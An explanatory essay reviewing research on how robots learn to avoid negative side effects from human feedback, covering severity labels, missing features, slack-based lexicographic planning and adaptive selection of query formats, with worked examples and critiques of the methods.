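# Human labels and taught features for side-effect penalties

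## Side effects that a robot's model leaves out

A robot has the task of pushing a box across a room as quickly as possible. A rug lies on the shortest path. The robot pushes the box straight over it and dirties it, because its model of the task has an entry for time and none for dirt. Researchers in automated planning call this kind of damage a *negative side effect*: an undesired effect of an agent's action that the agent's model of the task does not include. ("Agent" covers robots and software alike, anything that chooses actions in order to carry out a task.)

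Sometimes a person can make up for what the model lacks just by labeling actions with how severe their damage is, so that the agent can avoid the harmful ones when it plans. In other cases the agent cannot represent the damage, and the person must first teach it a new feature, which is a measurable aspect of the world such as the kind of floor under the box.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the rug as its running example. It covers effects that are unwelcome but not catastrophic, and that leave the agent able to finish its job. The robot has not malfunctioned, because the route over the rug is the best one given its model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) had already described the underlying cause. A designer who writes an objective about only one task in a large environment implicitly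 expresses indifference to the rest of that environment.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

### The model and the penalty

Most of this research represents the agent's model as a Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether it is pushing the box. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving one cell to the left. For each action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state and a *reward*, a number that scores the action. In the box example, the reward penalizes each step for the one unit of time it takes. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action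 to every state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

The reward has no term for dirt, so a detour around the rug that takes one extra step scores lower than the direct route. More computing power would only make the robot cross the rug more reliably.

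Not all side effects are negative. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. By this definition, the box-pushing robot causes side effects when it stirs the air, uses up battery, and clears the spot where the box used to stand. Nobody minds most of these, and the owner may even welcome the cleared floor. One family of methods penalises every departure from a baseline state of the room without asking people anything, but Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that this can penalise welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. Separating the two requires information about what people want.

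That information goes into a *penalty function*, $R_N(s,a)$, which is learned and gives the penalty for the side effect of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty might be zero for pushing the box over bare floor and large for pushing it over the rug. It depends on the person as well as the room, since one household would not mind a mark that another would pay to have cleaned. The planner uses the penalty alongside the task reward. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) combines the two in a weighted sum. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein keep them separate, partly because minutes of delay and the price of cleaning a rug have no common unit. Their planner puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a *slack*, the loss in task performance that a user accepts in return.

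A side effect is *unavoidable* when every way of completing the task produces it to some degree. If a rug covers the whole floor, for example, no penalty function can keep the robot from damaging it. The planner can at best choose the least damaging route, which requires distinguishing mild damage from severe.

Two more terms concern what the penalty can depend on. The agent's *state representation* is the set of variables in which it encodes a situation. A *feature* is a number computed from the state, such as the distance to a laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, define it as a function that takes high values where some aspect of the situation is strongly present and values near zero where it is absent. Many methods then treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. In the notation of Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026),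 in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the reward of a state is

$$R(s) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\phi(s),$$

where $\phi(s)$ lists the feature values and $\theta$ lists how much the person cares about each. Learning from a person means estimating $\theta$. If the list contains no feature for the thing the person cares about, there is no weight to estimate. A cleverer way of combining the features does not help either (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues make this point about neural networks as much as about weighted sums), because the choice of features already limits which rewards the robot can learn.

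### Unknown penalty and missing feature

Suppose the robot's state includes the type of surface under the box. The robot can then distinguish rug from bare floor, but it lacks the information that crossing the rug is bad. This is the *unknown penalty* gap. The 2021 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives the example of a robot that can observe the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable, so it does nothing to avoid making another.

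A *severity label* closes this gap. It is a person's judgement of how bad an effect is, usually on a scale of none, mild and severe. Because the state records the surface, a learner can generalize from a few answers about one rug to rugs in other rooms.

A designer could reasonably leave the surface type out of the state, since it doesn't affect how fast the box moves. Pushing the box on the rug and pushing it on the floorboards would then be the same state in the robot's representation. A person would correctly label the side effects "severe" on the rug and "none" on the floorboards, giving the learner two contradictory labels for that state. This is the *missing feature* gap, where the agent's representation lacks an aspect of the world that matters to the person.

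It is worth following the contradiction through to the robot's behaviour. Say that the learned penalty depends only on whether the robot is pushing the box, and that the learner averages the labels. Every push then gets the same middling cost. The total penalty of a route is that cost times the number of pushes, so the cheapest route is the one with the fewest pushes, and that is the route over the rug. The person has answered every question correctly and the robot does exactly what it did before. A thousand more labels would give a more precise average and the same path. (If the learner also had the robot's coordinates, it could memorise which cells are bad. That works until somebody moves the rug.)

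*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same problem with higher stakes. In its example, a self-driving car is trained in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. The trained agent can't distinguish a road with an ambulance nearby from a road without one, but continuing to drive is acceptable only when there is no ambulance. A single "unacceptable" label proves that at least one real situation matching this state is dangerous, but any number of "acceptable" labels is weak evidence that the state is safe, because the next matching situation may include an ambulance.

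They therefore advise against revising the driving policy based on such labels. Their agent learns to predict which states are likely to be blind spots and asks a human for help in those states. It has to make this prediction from features it does have, such as the size or colour of nearby vehicles, so the prediction fails if the missing feature correlates with none of them.

A robot that learns its own features from raw camera images and joint positions would in principle leave nothing out, but a person would have to produce a great deal of varied data to rule out other explanations of what they demonstrate. For example, a person who demonstrates carrying a cup around a laptop might care about the laptop, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that the same demonstration also fits a person who always keeps cups upright, or who likes curved paths.

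The remaining option is to teach the robot the missing feature first and the penalty afterwards. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes this for a robot that receives a correction its features cannot explain. The robot asks the person to teach the missing feature through feature traces, in which the person moves the robot from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. The robot then uses the new feature to interpret the original correction.

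A missing feature is hard to detect because a careless annotator also produces contradictory labels. Earlier work used a number to measure how consistently a person acts on their own preferences. The 2020 method uses the same number to measure how well the robot's features can explain the person's input. The data look much the same under either interpretation. Treating the conflict as human error is the more serious mistake, because the robot then discounts a person who was right.

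Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that a robot can learn the wrong reward from honest feedback when its representation of what matters in a situation differs from the person's. The person judges the situation using their own representation, but the robot interprets the judgement as though the person had used the robot's.

A person can also get around both gaps by moving the rug. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have the person rearrange the room so that the robot does less harm when it replans its task for the new layout, even though its model still contains nothing about side effects. This approach suits cases where the robot's representation is too poor to learn from feedback, if the person controls the room.

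### Kinds of feedback

A question that the agent puts to a person is a *query*. It may concern a state, an action, a feature or a *trajectory*, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions. Four kinds of feedback come up repeatedly:

- Approval: the person accepts or rejects a particular action in a particular state.
- Correction: the person watches the agent act, interrupts when it does something unacceptable, and supplies a better action.
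- Demonstration: the person performs the task, or a step of it, in an acceptable way for the agent to compare with its own policy.
- Ranking: the person puts two or more actions or trajectories in order, from better to worse.

Learners often infer more from demonstrations than the person meant. For example, a demonstration might show one good way to cross a room. If the learner treats every departure from that route as harmful, it will penalize other routes that the person would have been happy with.

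### Information, effort and foresight

How much information a label gives the agent depends partly on *label detail*, which is how finely the label distinguishes cases. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) notes. By the same arithmetic, a label with three severity levels carries at most about 1.6 bits. An exact penalty would carry more if people could give one reliably, but Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) cite evidence that people are bad at putting precise numbers on their preferences.

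A label that gives severity can still leave the reason for an objection unclear. In a household example from *CRAFT* (2026), a robot places a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person rejects the placement. The rejection fits both "keep drinks away from the laptop" and "keep drinks away from the edge", and it would still fit both if the person had said "severe" instead of "no". To distinguish between the two rules, the robot needs a reason or an answer about a different placement.

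*Annotator effort* includes time, physical work and mental load, much of which is missed by counting answers. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions time per query as an alternative. The two measures can easily give different results, since a single demonstration may require guiding a heavy arm through an entire task, while an approval takes one word. Corrections require somebody to watch the robot throughout, including the long stretches in which it does nothing wrong. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein point out that even approval can be difficult, because a person who sees an action in isolation can tell little about what the agent is doing overall. Teaching features also takes effort. Bobu, Peng and colleagues concluded from their review of over 100 papers that a better-structured representation always requires more human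 work.

Much of the research assumes that a person can judge an effect that has not happened yet. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* assumes that the human knows the true severity of every action, that the agent does not, and that any answer the human gives is immediate and accurate. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein make a more modest assumption, that users can generally estimate side effects by observing the agent's behaviour and its consequences where it is deployed. If people learn how bad an effect is by seeing it, the first instance, such as a dirtied rug, must happen before anyone can label it, and a person asked about an action that nobody has watched has to predict how bad its effects would be.

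Designers have failed to predict some side effects. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. According to the 2021 article by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, this problem emerged only after the product had gone on sale in Asia. Users might predict such effects better because they know who sleeps on the floor in their home, but they would also have to know what the vacuum does when it meets hair.

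## Severity labels for a planner that does not know its side effects

A robot may be able to tell rug from bare floor but have no penalty for dirtying the rug. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) proposed a way for people to close this unknown penalty gap after the robot has started work. Their 2022 journal article, the source of the rug example, extends the method. The robot asks people about actions, learns a penalty function from the answers, and plans its task again.

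The original reward stays unchanged. Designers have usually tested it for more important behavior than avoiding rugs, such as a self-driving car yielding to pedestrians. Rewriting the reward could corrupt the parts that produce this behavior, and would require taking the system out of service to test it again.

### From answers to a new plan

In the simplest version, the robot picks a state and an action at random, never the same pair twice, and asks a person how bad that action would be in that state. For example, it might ask about pushing the box one cell to the left when the box is on the rug. The answer becomes a number, the penalty $R_N(s,a)$ for that pair. A budget limits the number of questions.

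The robot will still encounter many pairs that nobody has labelled. To predict their penalties, it fits a *random forest*, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The forest predicts a penalty from features of the state, so the robot can use a few answers about one rug to estimate penalties for others.

The labels achieve very little unless the planner also predicts penalties for unlabelled actions. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein gave a simulated box-pushing robot a budget of 500 judgements on the actions along its own route. In one version, the robot avoided only the exact actions that the judge had rejected, and it did about as much damage as a robot with no feedback. When one action was ruled out, it switched to another that was just as bad or worse, because it had no label for that one. Predicting penalties for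 the unlabelled actions reduced the damage.

The robot then solves its task again with two objectives, the original reward and the predicted penalty.

### Task first, within a slack

The planner ranks the two objectives *lexicographically*. It first finds the policies that do best on the task and uses the penalty only to choose among them. Applied strictly, this ordering would not protect the rug, because the planner would rule out the slower detour before comparing any penalties.

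Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened the order by adding slack. (Their example is a driver who wants to arrive early but might accept a slightly longer trip if the car can drive itself for more of the way.) Write $C^\pi$ for the expected cost of the task under policy $\pi$, for instance the number of steps, $C^*$ for the lowest possible cost, and $N^\pi$ for the expected total penalty. With slack $\delta$, the robot solves

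$$\min_\pi N^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad C^\pi \le C^* + \delta.$$

Saisubramanian and colleagues estimate how much slack the robot needs by solving the task twice. The first solution may use every action and gives the lowest possible cost. The second excludes every action that has a side effect and gives the lowest cost of a harmless policy. The difference between the two costs is the least slack that lets the robot avoid side effects altogether. If no policy can reach the goal without the harmful actions, the side effects are unavoidable. The calculation then returns infinity, and the user has to pick a slack.

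The algorithm returns the slack needed to avoid side effects completely, which may be more than the user wants to allow. In the paper's example, a robot needs a slack of 50% of its best task value to avoid all side effects, while a slack of 25% would leave an expected penalty of only three. Many users would prefer 25%, but the algorithm returns 50%. The planner will also use whatever slack it has, even to prevent very little damage.

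### Three routes and three kinds of label

An invented example shows how the kind of label changes the robot's choice. The robot can take three routes. Route A takes 10 steps and has one severe side effect, with a penalty of 10. Route B takes 11 steps and has one mild side effect, with a penalty of 5. Route C takes 16 steps and does no harm. (The example ignores discounting, which comes up below.)

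Somebody who states exact penalties gives the robot these true numbers. Saisubramanian and colleagues also consider people who only approve or reject. A *strict* judge rejects every harmful action. A *lenient* judge rejects only severe harm. A bare rejection carries no number, so the robot gives every rejected action the same fixed penalty, which the authors set to the largest penalty in the problem. Approved actions get zero. The robot then works with these figures:

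| Route | Steps | Penalty from exact or severity labels | Penalty from strict labels | Penalty from lenient labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Labels of none, mild and severe give the same column as exact penalties if the designer has attached 0, 5 and 10 to the three levels.)

With a slack of 2, the robot can take at most 12 steps, so it has to choose between A and B. With severity labels it takes B, which has half the penalty of A and needs one more step. With strict labels, A and B have the same penalty. The method breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot takes A, the more damaging route, even though the judge was right to reject both.

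With a slack of 6, the robot can take any of the three routes. With severity labels or strict labels, it takes C. With lenient labels, B and C both have a penalty of zero and B is faster, so the robot takes B and leaves a mild stain, even though the owner had agreed to wait 16 steps for a clean rug.

Lenient labels would distort the slack estimate too. With the true penalties, the estimate is 16 − 10 = 6. With lenient labels, route B counts as harmless and the estimate is 11 − 10 = 1, so the owner would never find out that a clean route exists with a slack of 6.

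Strict labels fail when every route within the slack does some harm, because the robot then has to tell mild harm from severe. It can still count rejected actions and choose a route with one over a route with three. Lenient labels fail when a harmless route is within the slack, because they don't distinguish it from a mildly harmful one. A yes-or-no label has only one threshold, and the best threshold depends on the slack and the layout of the room, which somebody judging one action at a time usually doesn't know.

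Severity labels also don't specify how much worse a severe effect is than a mild one, so the designer has to choose the numbers. The exact values matter when routes differ in how many effects they have. If a mild stain has a penalty of 5 and a severe one has a penalty of 10, two mild stains count as exactly as bad as one severe stain, and the person giving the labels may well disagree.

### Slack or a weighted sum

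*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, which Saisubramanian co-wrote, uses a weighted sum instead of an ordering. If each unit of penalty counts as $w$ steps, the totals for routes A, B and C are $10 + 10w$, $11 + 5w$ and $16$. The robot takes A when $w$ is below 0.2, B when it is between 0.2 and 1, and C when it is above 1. To choose $w$, the user has to decide how many steps a unit of damage is worth, whereas setting a slack only requires deciding how late the robot may be.

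A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable plan. Suppose route B took 14 steps. It would beat A only if $w$ were above 0.8 and C only if $w$ were below 0.4, so no weight selects it. A user who allowed a slack of 4 would get route B. Wray and colleagues proved the general point by constructing a small decision problem whose lexicographic solution would need contradictory weights.

On the other hand, a weighted sum takes account of how much each extra step achieves. With the original numbers and a slack of 6, the lexicographic planner chooses C over B, taking five more steps to prevent one mild stain, because the slack allows it. A weighted planner with $w = 0.5$ stays with B. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that their lexicographic method has this weakness.

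There is also a technical problem with slack. The formula above limits the cost of the whole plan. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, define slack this way for SSPs, which are problems where an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The 2020 and 2022 papers on side effects instead present a rule from Wray and colleagues that gives each state its own small allowance,

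$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta,$$

and removes any action that is worse than the best action in that state by more than $\eta$. Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*: each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before it. The rule protects against a robot that uses up its allowance in every state forever, since those losses add up to $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$.

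This rule is much too strict for a robot that needs to make one detour. The experiments use $\gamma = 0.95$, so the allowance in each state is a twentieth of the slack. If routes A and B split at the first step, the eleventh step of B has a discounted cost of $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6. To permit that step, the user would have to set a slack of about 12, even though the whole of route A has a discounted cost of only about 8. Miura and colleagues warn that rules of this kind can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. Applied literally, the rule would also undermine the slack estimate, because the argument for that estimate is based on slack being a limit on the whole plan. The simulated robots avoided side effects with estimated slacks, so the software presumably applied a looser allowance, an option that Wray and colleagues mention.

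Miura and colleagues also show that the best policy may involve randomness. With a slack of 2, a robot that takes route C on one trip in five and route B on the others averages 12 steps and a penalty of 4, compared with a penalty of 5 for always taking B. They add that policies without randomness can still be useful when people need to interpret the agent's behavior. A household robot seems like a good example.

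### When the task should not come first

Putting the task ahead of the penalty makes sense only if people will tolerate the damage. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people online, with 180 valid responses for each of two settings. About 77% were willing to tolerate a household robot with effects such as spraying water on the wall while cleaning the floor. For a self-driving car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs. These are reactions to written descriptions, and people might feel differently in the car. Still, the drop from 88% to 57% is a reason to ask about severity, since using one label for both effects would hide the difference.

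Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that the order may have to change for dangerous effects. *LexiSafe* (2026), a method for learning policies from recorded data, minimizes safety costs before it improves the reward. In its tests, increasing the weight on crashes in an ordinary weighted objective did not reliably reduce violations. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose shortest path crosses an unsafe region. If safety comes first, the agent goes all the way around the region, but with a weighted penalty it takes a shorter path and spends some time inside. Putting safety first sets no limit on delay, so in the three-route example the robot would take route C even if it were 160 steps long.

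Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, let the order of objectives vary with the context. Their car puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas and travel time first on a highway. The algorithm computes a plan for each context separately. These plans may conflict where contexts meet and leave the car driving in circles, so the algorithm checks that the car can reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the algorithm revises the plans for the lower-priority contexts first.

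### Tests in two simulated worlds

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method on box pushing and driving, using grids of 15 by 15 cells. In the box world, every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box has a penalty of 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another, and none on the rest. In the driving world, a car can cross a cell slowly at a cost of 2 or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which has a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The researchers made five layouts of each world and averaged their results over 100 trials.

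The feedback was simulated, and the answers were always prompt and correct. The penalties took only three values, so an exact penalty gave the robot the same information as a label of none, mild or severe. The researchers compared robots using each kind of feedback with one that had a perfect penalty function and one that never asked for feedback.

When the side effects were avoidable, both exact penalties and strict labels reduced the damage substantially after about 500 random questions. Lenient labels did worse because the robot never learned about the mild effects. We would expect this from the three-route example, since a harmless policy existed and the estimated slack was large enough to allow it.

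Five hundred answers is a lot for what the robot had to learn, though. In the box world, the forest used two features, whether the robot was pushing and what surface was under the box, which make six combinations. In the driving world, it used speed, puddle and pedestrian, which make eight. Only two combinations in each world carry a penalty. With error-free answers, someone who could choose the questions would need fewer than ten in either world. Many of the questions presumably repeated harmless cases. The researchers tried budgets of up to 7,000 questions, far more than any household would answer.

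They also tested feedback that does not use random questions:

- Corrections needed few samples, because each one supplies an acceptable action.
- Demonstrations were less dependable. The robot marked its own action as harmful wherever the demonstrator had done something different. It learned nothing about states that the demonstrator never visited, and sometimes the demonstrated behaviour was too slow for the slack. More demonstrations did not always reduce the damage, although even poor results beat asking nothing.
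- Exploration needed no questions. The robot tried out random actions in a simulator and received a penalty for each harmful one. It did this with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and the results were largely similar. All three versions mostly covered the area around the robot's usual route, which is often the part that matters. But a designer has to put the penalties into the simulator, and a designer who knew them could have given them to the robot in the first place.

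The researchers also tested a rival method that penalizes departures from a baseline state. It did poorly with penalties learned from random questions, and sometimes came close to the perfect robot with the true ones. The researchers had to adapt the method to a setting that violates its assumptions, so this is weak evidence against it.

The tests of unavoidable side effects used box-world layouts in which every path to the goal crossed a harmful surface. The slack estimate is infinite in such layouts, so the tests set slack to 15% of the expected task cost, because the avoidable problems had typically needed no more than that. Strict labels now did worse, because the robot could no longer avoid harm and had no way to tell the mild surface from the severe one. Demonstrations did about as well as the other methods here.

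*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* reports similar results for unavoidable effects in the driving world, but according to the 2022 article, that world has no unavoidable effects, because the car can always slow down. The evidence on unavoidable effects therefore comes from one simulated world.

In a further test, the researchers gave the robot between 40% and 100% of the estimated slack, with 7,000 questions or 100 episodes of exploration. More slack tended to reduce damage, and the task cost rose only slightly. With some kinds of feedback, extra slack did not help, since a robot that has not learned which actions are harmful cannot use extra time to avoid them.

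### Removing the feature that matters

In all of these tests, the state contained the information the penalty depended on. The researchers then removed the surface type from the box world's representation, and puddles and pedestrians from the driving world's. Labels helped much less after this change, which left the forest with only whether the robot was pushing in the box world and the car's speed in the driving world.

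In the box world, every push gets the same average penalty, so the planner still takes the shortest route, as in the earlier rug example. But in driving, every fast move gets the same moderate penalty, whether on dry road or in puddles. This encourages the car to slow down, but not at puddles in particular. It can use up its slack driving slowly along an empty dry street and then drive fast past a pedestrian.

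This result weakens a claim in the same article. Saisubramanian and colleagues write that their method extends naturally to cases where one model state represents several real situations with different severities, because the robot can use the expected penalty. The method still runs, but in both worlds the expected penalty fails to show where the harm is.

They also compared labels with rearranging the room, in a box world whose states left out the surface type. After seeing at most five of the robot's runs, a simulated helper could choose a change to the room that prevented the avoidable damage. Feedback with a budget of 500 did not prevent it. The comparison is unfair to feedback because the robot had a slack of zero as well as a missing feature, so it would have rejected any detour regardless of what it had learned.

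### Questions that people would struggle to answer

No real person answered any of the robot's questions. Some of the questions asked for exact penalties for random states and actions, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call unrealistic to expect from people. Someone may be sure that a stained rug is worse than a scuffed floor without knowing whether it is twice or ten times as bad, and a wrong number would train the wrong penalty function.

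People who approve or reject an action don't have to assign numbers, but they still have to judge the action in isolation, which is difficult. The authors consider random pairs often infeasible to judge. For example, a random draw may put the box in a corner that the robot would never visit.

Corrections avoid this but require constant supervision. The robot also treats every action other than the correction as unacceptable in that state, although several others may have been fine. Demonstrations take less supervision but don't distinguish mild harm from severe harm. None of the tests included late or mistaken answers, which the authors expect from real people.

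The method also attaches each penalty to one action in one state, so it can't handle damage that depends on a sequence of actions unless the total penalty can be split among the individual actions. The paper suggested combining several kinds of feedback as future work, and *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* pursued this by having the robot choose which kind to request.

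## Choosing how detailed a label to ask for

In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand and colleagues present a method they call *adaptive feedback selection*. Each time the robot asks for feedback, it first picks the states it most needs to ask about, then the question format that should teach it the most relative to the effort required of the person.

The survey *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists one earlier method for choosing among several types of question and calls it a rare example. That method was tested only on simulated people. Anand and colleagues also tested theirs on 30 real people, who had no chance to name a severity.

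### How the robot records an answer

The running example is a robot arm that carries a block across a table to a bin by the shortest path. Hitting a cardboard box on the way is a mild side effect, and hitting a glass bowl is a severe one. The robot classifies the side effect of each action in each state as none, mild or severe, and adds a penalty of 0, 5 or 10 to the task cost. In the simulations each step adds 1 to that cost, so one mild side effect counts as much as five extra steps.

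The question can take six formats:

| Format | What the person does | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | Accepted: none. Rejected: severe |
| Annotated approval | Does the same and names the severity of a rejected action | None, mild or severe |
| Correction | Watches the robot follow its plan and replaces a bad action | Replacement: none. Every other action in that state: severe |
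| Annotated correction | Does the same and names the severity of the robot's action | Replacement: none. Robot's action: mild or severe |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two random actions | Chosen action: none. Other action: severe |
| Demonstration | Shows one safe action | Robot's planned action: none if it matches, severe if it doesn't |

Only the two annotated formats can produce the label "mild". A plain rejection always becomes "severe", as it did with the strict judge in the earlier experiments. If the person rejects both collisions without naming a severity, both are labeled "severe", so the arm will break the bowl rather than hit the cardboard whenever that saves a step.

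Some formats create errors even when the person answers perfectly. In a ranking question about two equally unsafe actions, the person picks either one, and the robot records that action as harmless. Corrections have a similar problem when every action does damage, because the person supplies the least harmful action and the robot records it as harmless.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) trained simulated robots on one feedback format at a time and measured how well they predicted each severity class. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a robot's "mild" predictions that were right with the share of mild effects it found. A score of 0 means the robot never identified a mild effect correctly, and 1 is perfect. In two settings with vases and one with box pushing, plain corrections,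 plain approval and demonstrations all scored 0 on mild effects because none of these formats can produce a mild label. Annotated corrections scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.89.

Naming the severity also helped with the severe class, because mild effects were no longer mixed into it. In the vase setting with avoidable effects, the score for severe effects rose from 0.60 with plain corrections to 1.00 with annotated ones.

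Annotated approval, however, scored the same as plain approval in every class, including 0 for mild effects. Anand and Saisubramanian don't explain this. Perhaps none of the robot's random questions involved a mild effect, so the person could not label one as mild and both formats gave it the same labels.

### Choosing where to ask

The robot therefore tries to ask about the kinds of states where its predictions have been wrong. It uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group states with similar features, on the assumption that they have similar side effects. Each round, it asks about some states from every cluster and compares the answers with its predictions. In the next round, it asks more questions about the clusters where its predictions were worse.

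To measure how wrong it was about a state, the robot works out what share of the available actions falls into each severity class. It does this once for the labels from people, giving $\hat p$, and once for its earlier predictions, giving $\hat q$. It then computes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)=\sum_{l}\hat p(l)\,\log\frac{\hat p(l)}{\hat q(l)},$$

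where $l$ runs over the three classes. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares agree.

Anand and colleagues work through an example with four actions per state. In one round, the robot uses annotated approval to ask about the third action, and the person calls its effect mild. The robot has so little data that it still predicts no side effects. In the next round, it uses plain approval to ask about the first action in a similar state. The person rejects the action, and the robot records it as severe. That state now has one action labeled severe and three labeled harmless, so $\hat p = (0.75, 0, 0.25)$. The robot had predicted four harmless actions, so $\hat q = (1, 0, 0)$.

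They conclude that the prediction was wrong and that the robot should ask more about states like this one, which is sensible. But the divergence that is supposed to show this is infinite:

$$0.75\log\frac{0.75}{1}+0.25\log\frac{0.25}{0}=\infty.$$

The divergence also becomes infinite whenever a person reports a severity class the robot had not predicted for any action in that state. This happens constantly early on, because the robot starts out predicting that everything is harmless. An infinite value breaks the next step, where the robot divides each cluster's divergence by the total.

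The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which gives every class at least a small probability. Anand and colleagues do not describe any smoothing. Their formulas include a small constant for numerical stability, but it is in the rule for choosing a format and has no effect here. Since the software ran, it presumably smooths somewhere, and the amount matters. If each class the robot did not predict gets a probability of 0.01, the divergence in the example is about 0.60. With 0.0001 it is about 1.74, and the cluster would get a larger share of the questions.

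The divergence is larger for missed harm than for a false alarm, which seems right for a safety method. If the robot had predicted one severe action and the person had found all four actions harmless, the divergence would have been only 0.29.

More worryingly, the shares don't record which action is harmful. Suppose a person labels moving left as severe, and the robot predicts that moving right is severe. The label and the prediction both give (0.75, 0, 0.25), so the divergence is zero. The robot would have no reason to ask again about that state, and it might well move left. The 2024 formula summed over individual actions instead.

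The robot converts the clusters' average divergences into weights that add up to 1, then divides its questions among the clusters by weight. If it can ask about ten states and the weights are 0.58, 0.27 and 0.15, rounding down gives the clusters five, two and one. The two remaining states go to the cluster with the largest weight. Every cluster gets at least one state, so the robot keeps checking even where it has been right.

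The simulated worlds made the clustering easy. In one, a robot crosses a city where the only relevant combinations of features are concrete, dry grass and grass with a puddle, which have no side effect, a mild one and a severe one, respectively. With three clusters, the robot can group its states by severity before anyone answers a question. A real kitchen has many more features, most of them irrelevant to damage, and k-means does not identify the relevant ones.

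### Choosing the format

The robot uses one format for the whole batch of states. It picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in format $f$, and $C(f)$ is the time or mental effort it takes them. $V_f$ is the average divergence between people's labels and the robot's predictions after it has retrained on answers in that format. The second term is a bonus for formats that the robot has rarely received. In it, $t$ is the current round number, $n_f$ is the number of answers received in format $f$, and $\epsilon$ is the small constant mentioned above.

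Anand and colleagues call $V_f$ the information gain and write that the robot chooses the format that maximizes it. But the formula divides by $V_f$, so a larger value makes a format less attractive. The 2024 paper defines information gain as the *inverse* of the divergence, which matches the formula, so the later wording is misleading. If the divergence is small after retraining, the robot can reproduce the answers it was given, which suggests that it has learned from them.

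The wording is especially confusing because the article also uses "information gain" for the measure that weights the clusters. That measure compares new answers with *old* predictions. A large divergence is desirable there because it means the robot learned something new from the answers.

$V_f$ can be small even if the robot has learned nothing. If the robot predicts that every action is harmless and the person approves every action, the divergence is zero and the format's estimated usefulness is infinite. $V_f$ also starts at zero for every format, so the first choice of format requires dividing by zero.

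The bonus makes the robot try every format early on. Each question counts against the robot's budget whether or not the person answers, but $n_f$ counts only answers. So by the formula, the robot would keep asking for demonstrations from someone who has ignored every request for one.

The costs and probabilities matter a great deal here, and in the 2024 simulations the researchers simply assumed them. The last column divides the probability of an answer by its cost:

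| Format | Probability of an answer | Cost | Probability / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.60 | 5 | 0.120 |
| Annotated correction | 0.65 | 6 | 0.108 |
| Correction | 0.70 | 8 | 0.088 |
| Annotated approval | 0.60 | 7 | 0.086 |
| Approval | 0.50 | 9 | 0.056 |

These numbers are strange. An answer that names a severity counts as less effort than a plain one, although the person does everything the plain format requires and also names the severity. Approval (saying yes or no) counts as the most effort and demonstration as the least. Leaving the bonus aside, the robot would choose approval over demonstration only if approval left less than half as much divergence.

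The robot often chose approval anyway. When Anand and Saisubramanian gave all formats the same cost and probability, it tried several at first and later settled on approval or annotated approval. They suggest this is because a correction concerns only actions in the robot's current plan, whereas an approval question can concern any action. In box pushing, corrections followed by approvals led to less damage than the reverse order. They argue that nobody could work out the best order by hand for every task, which is a reason to let the robot choose it.

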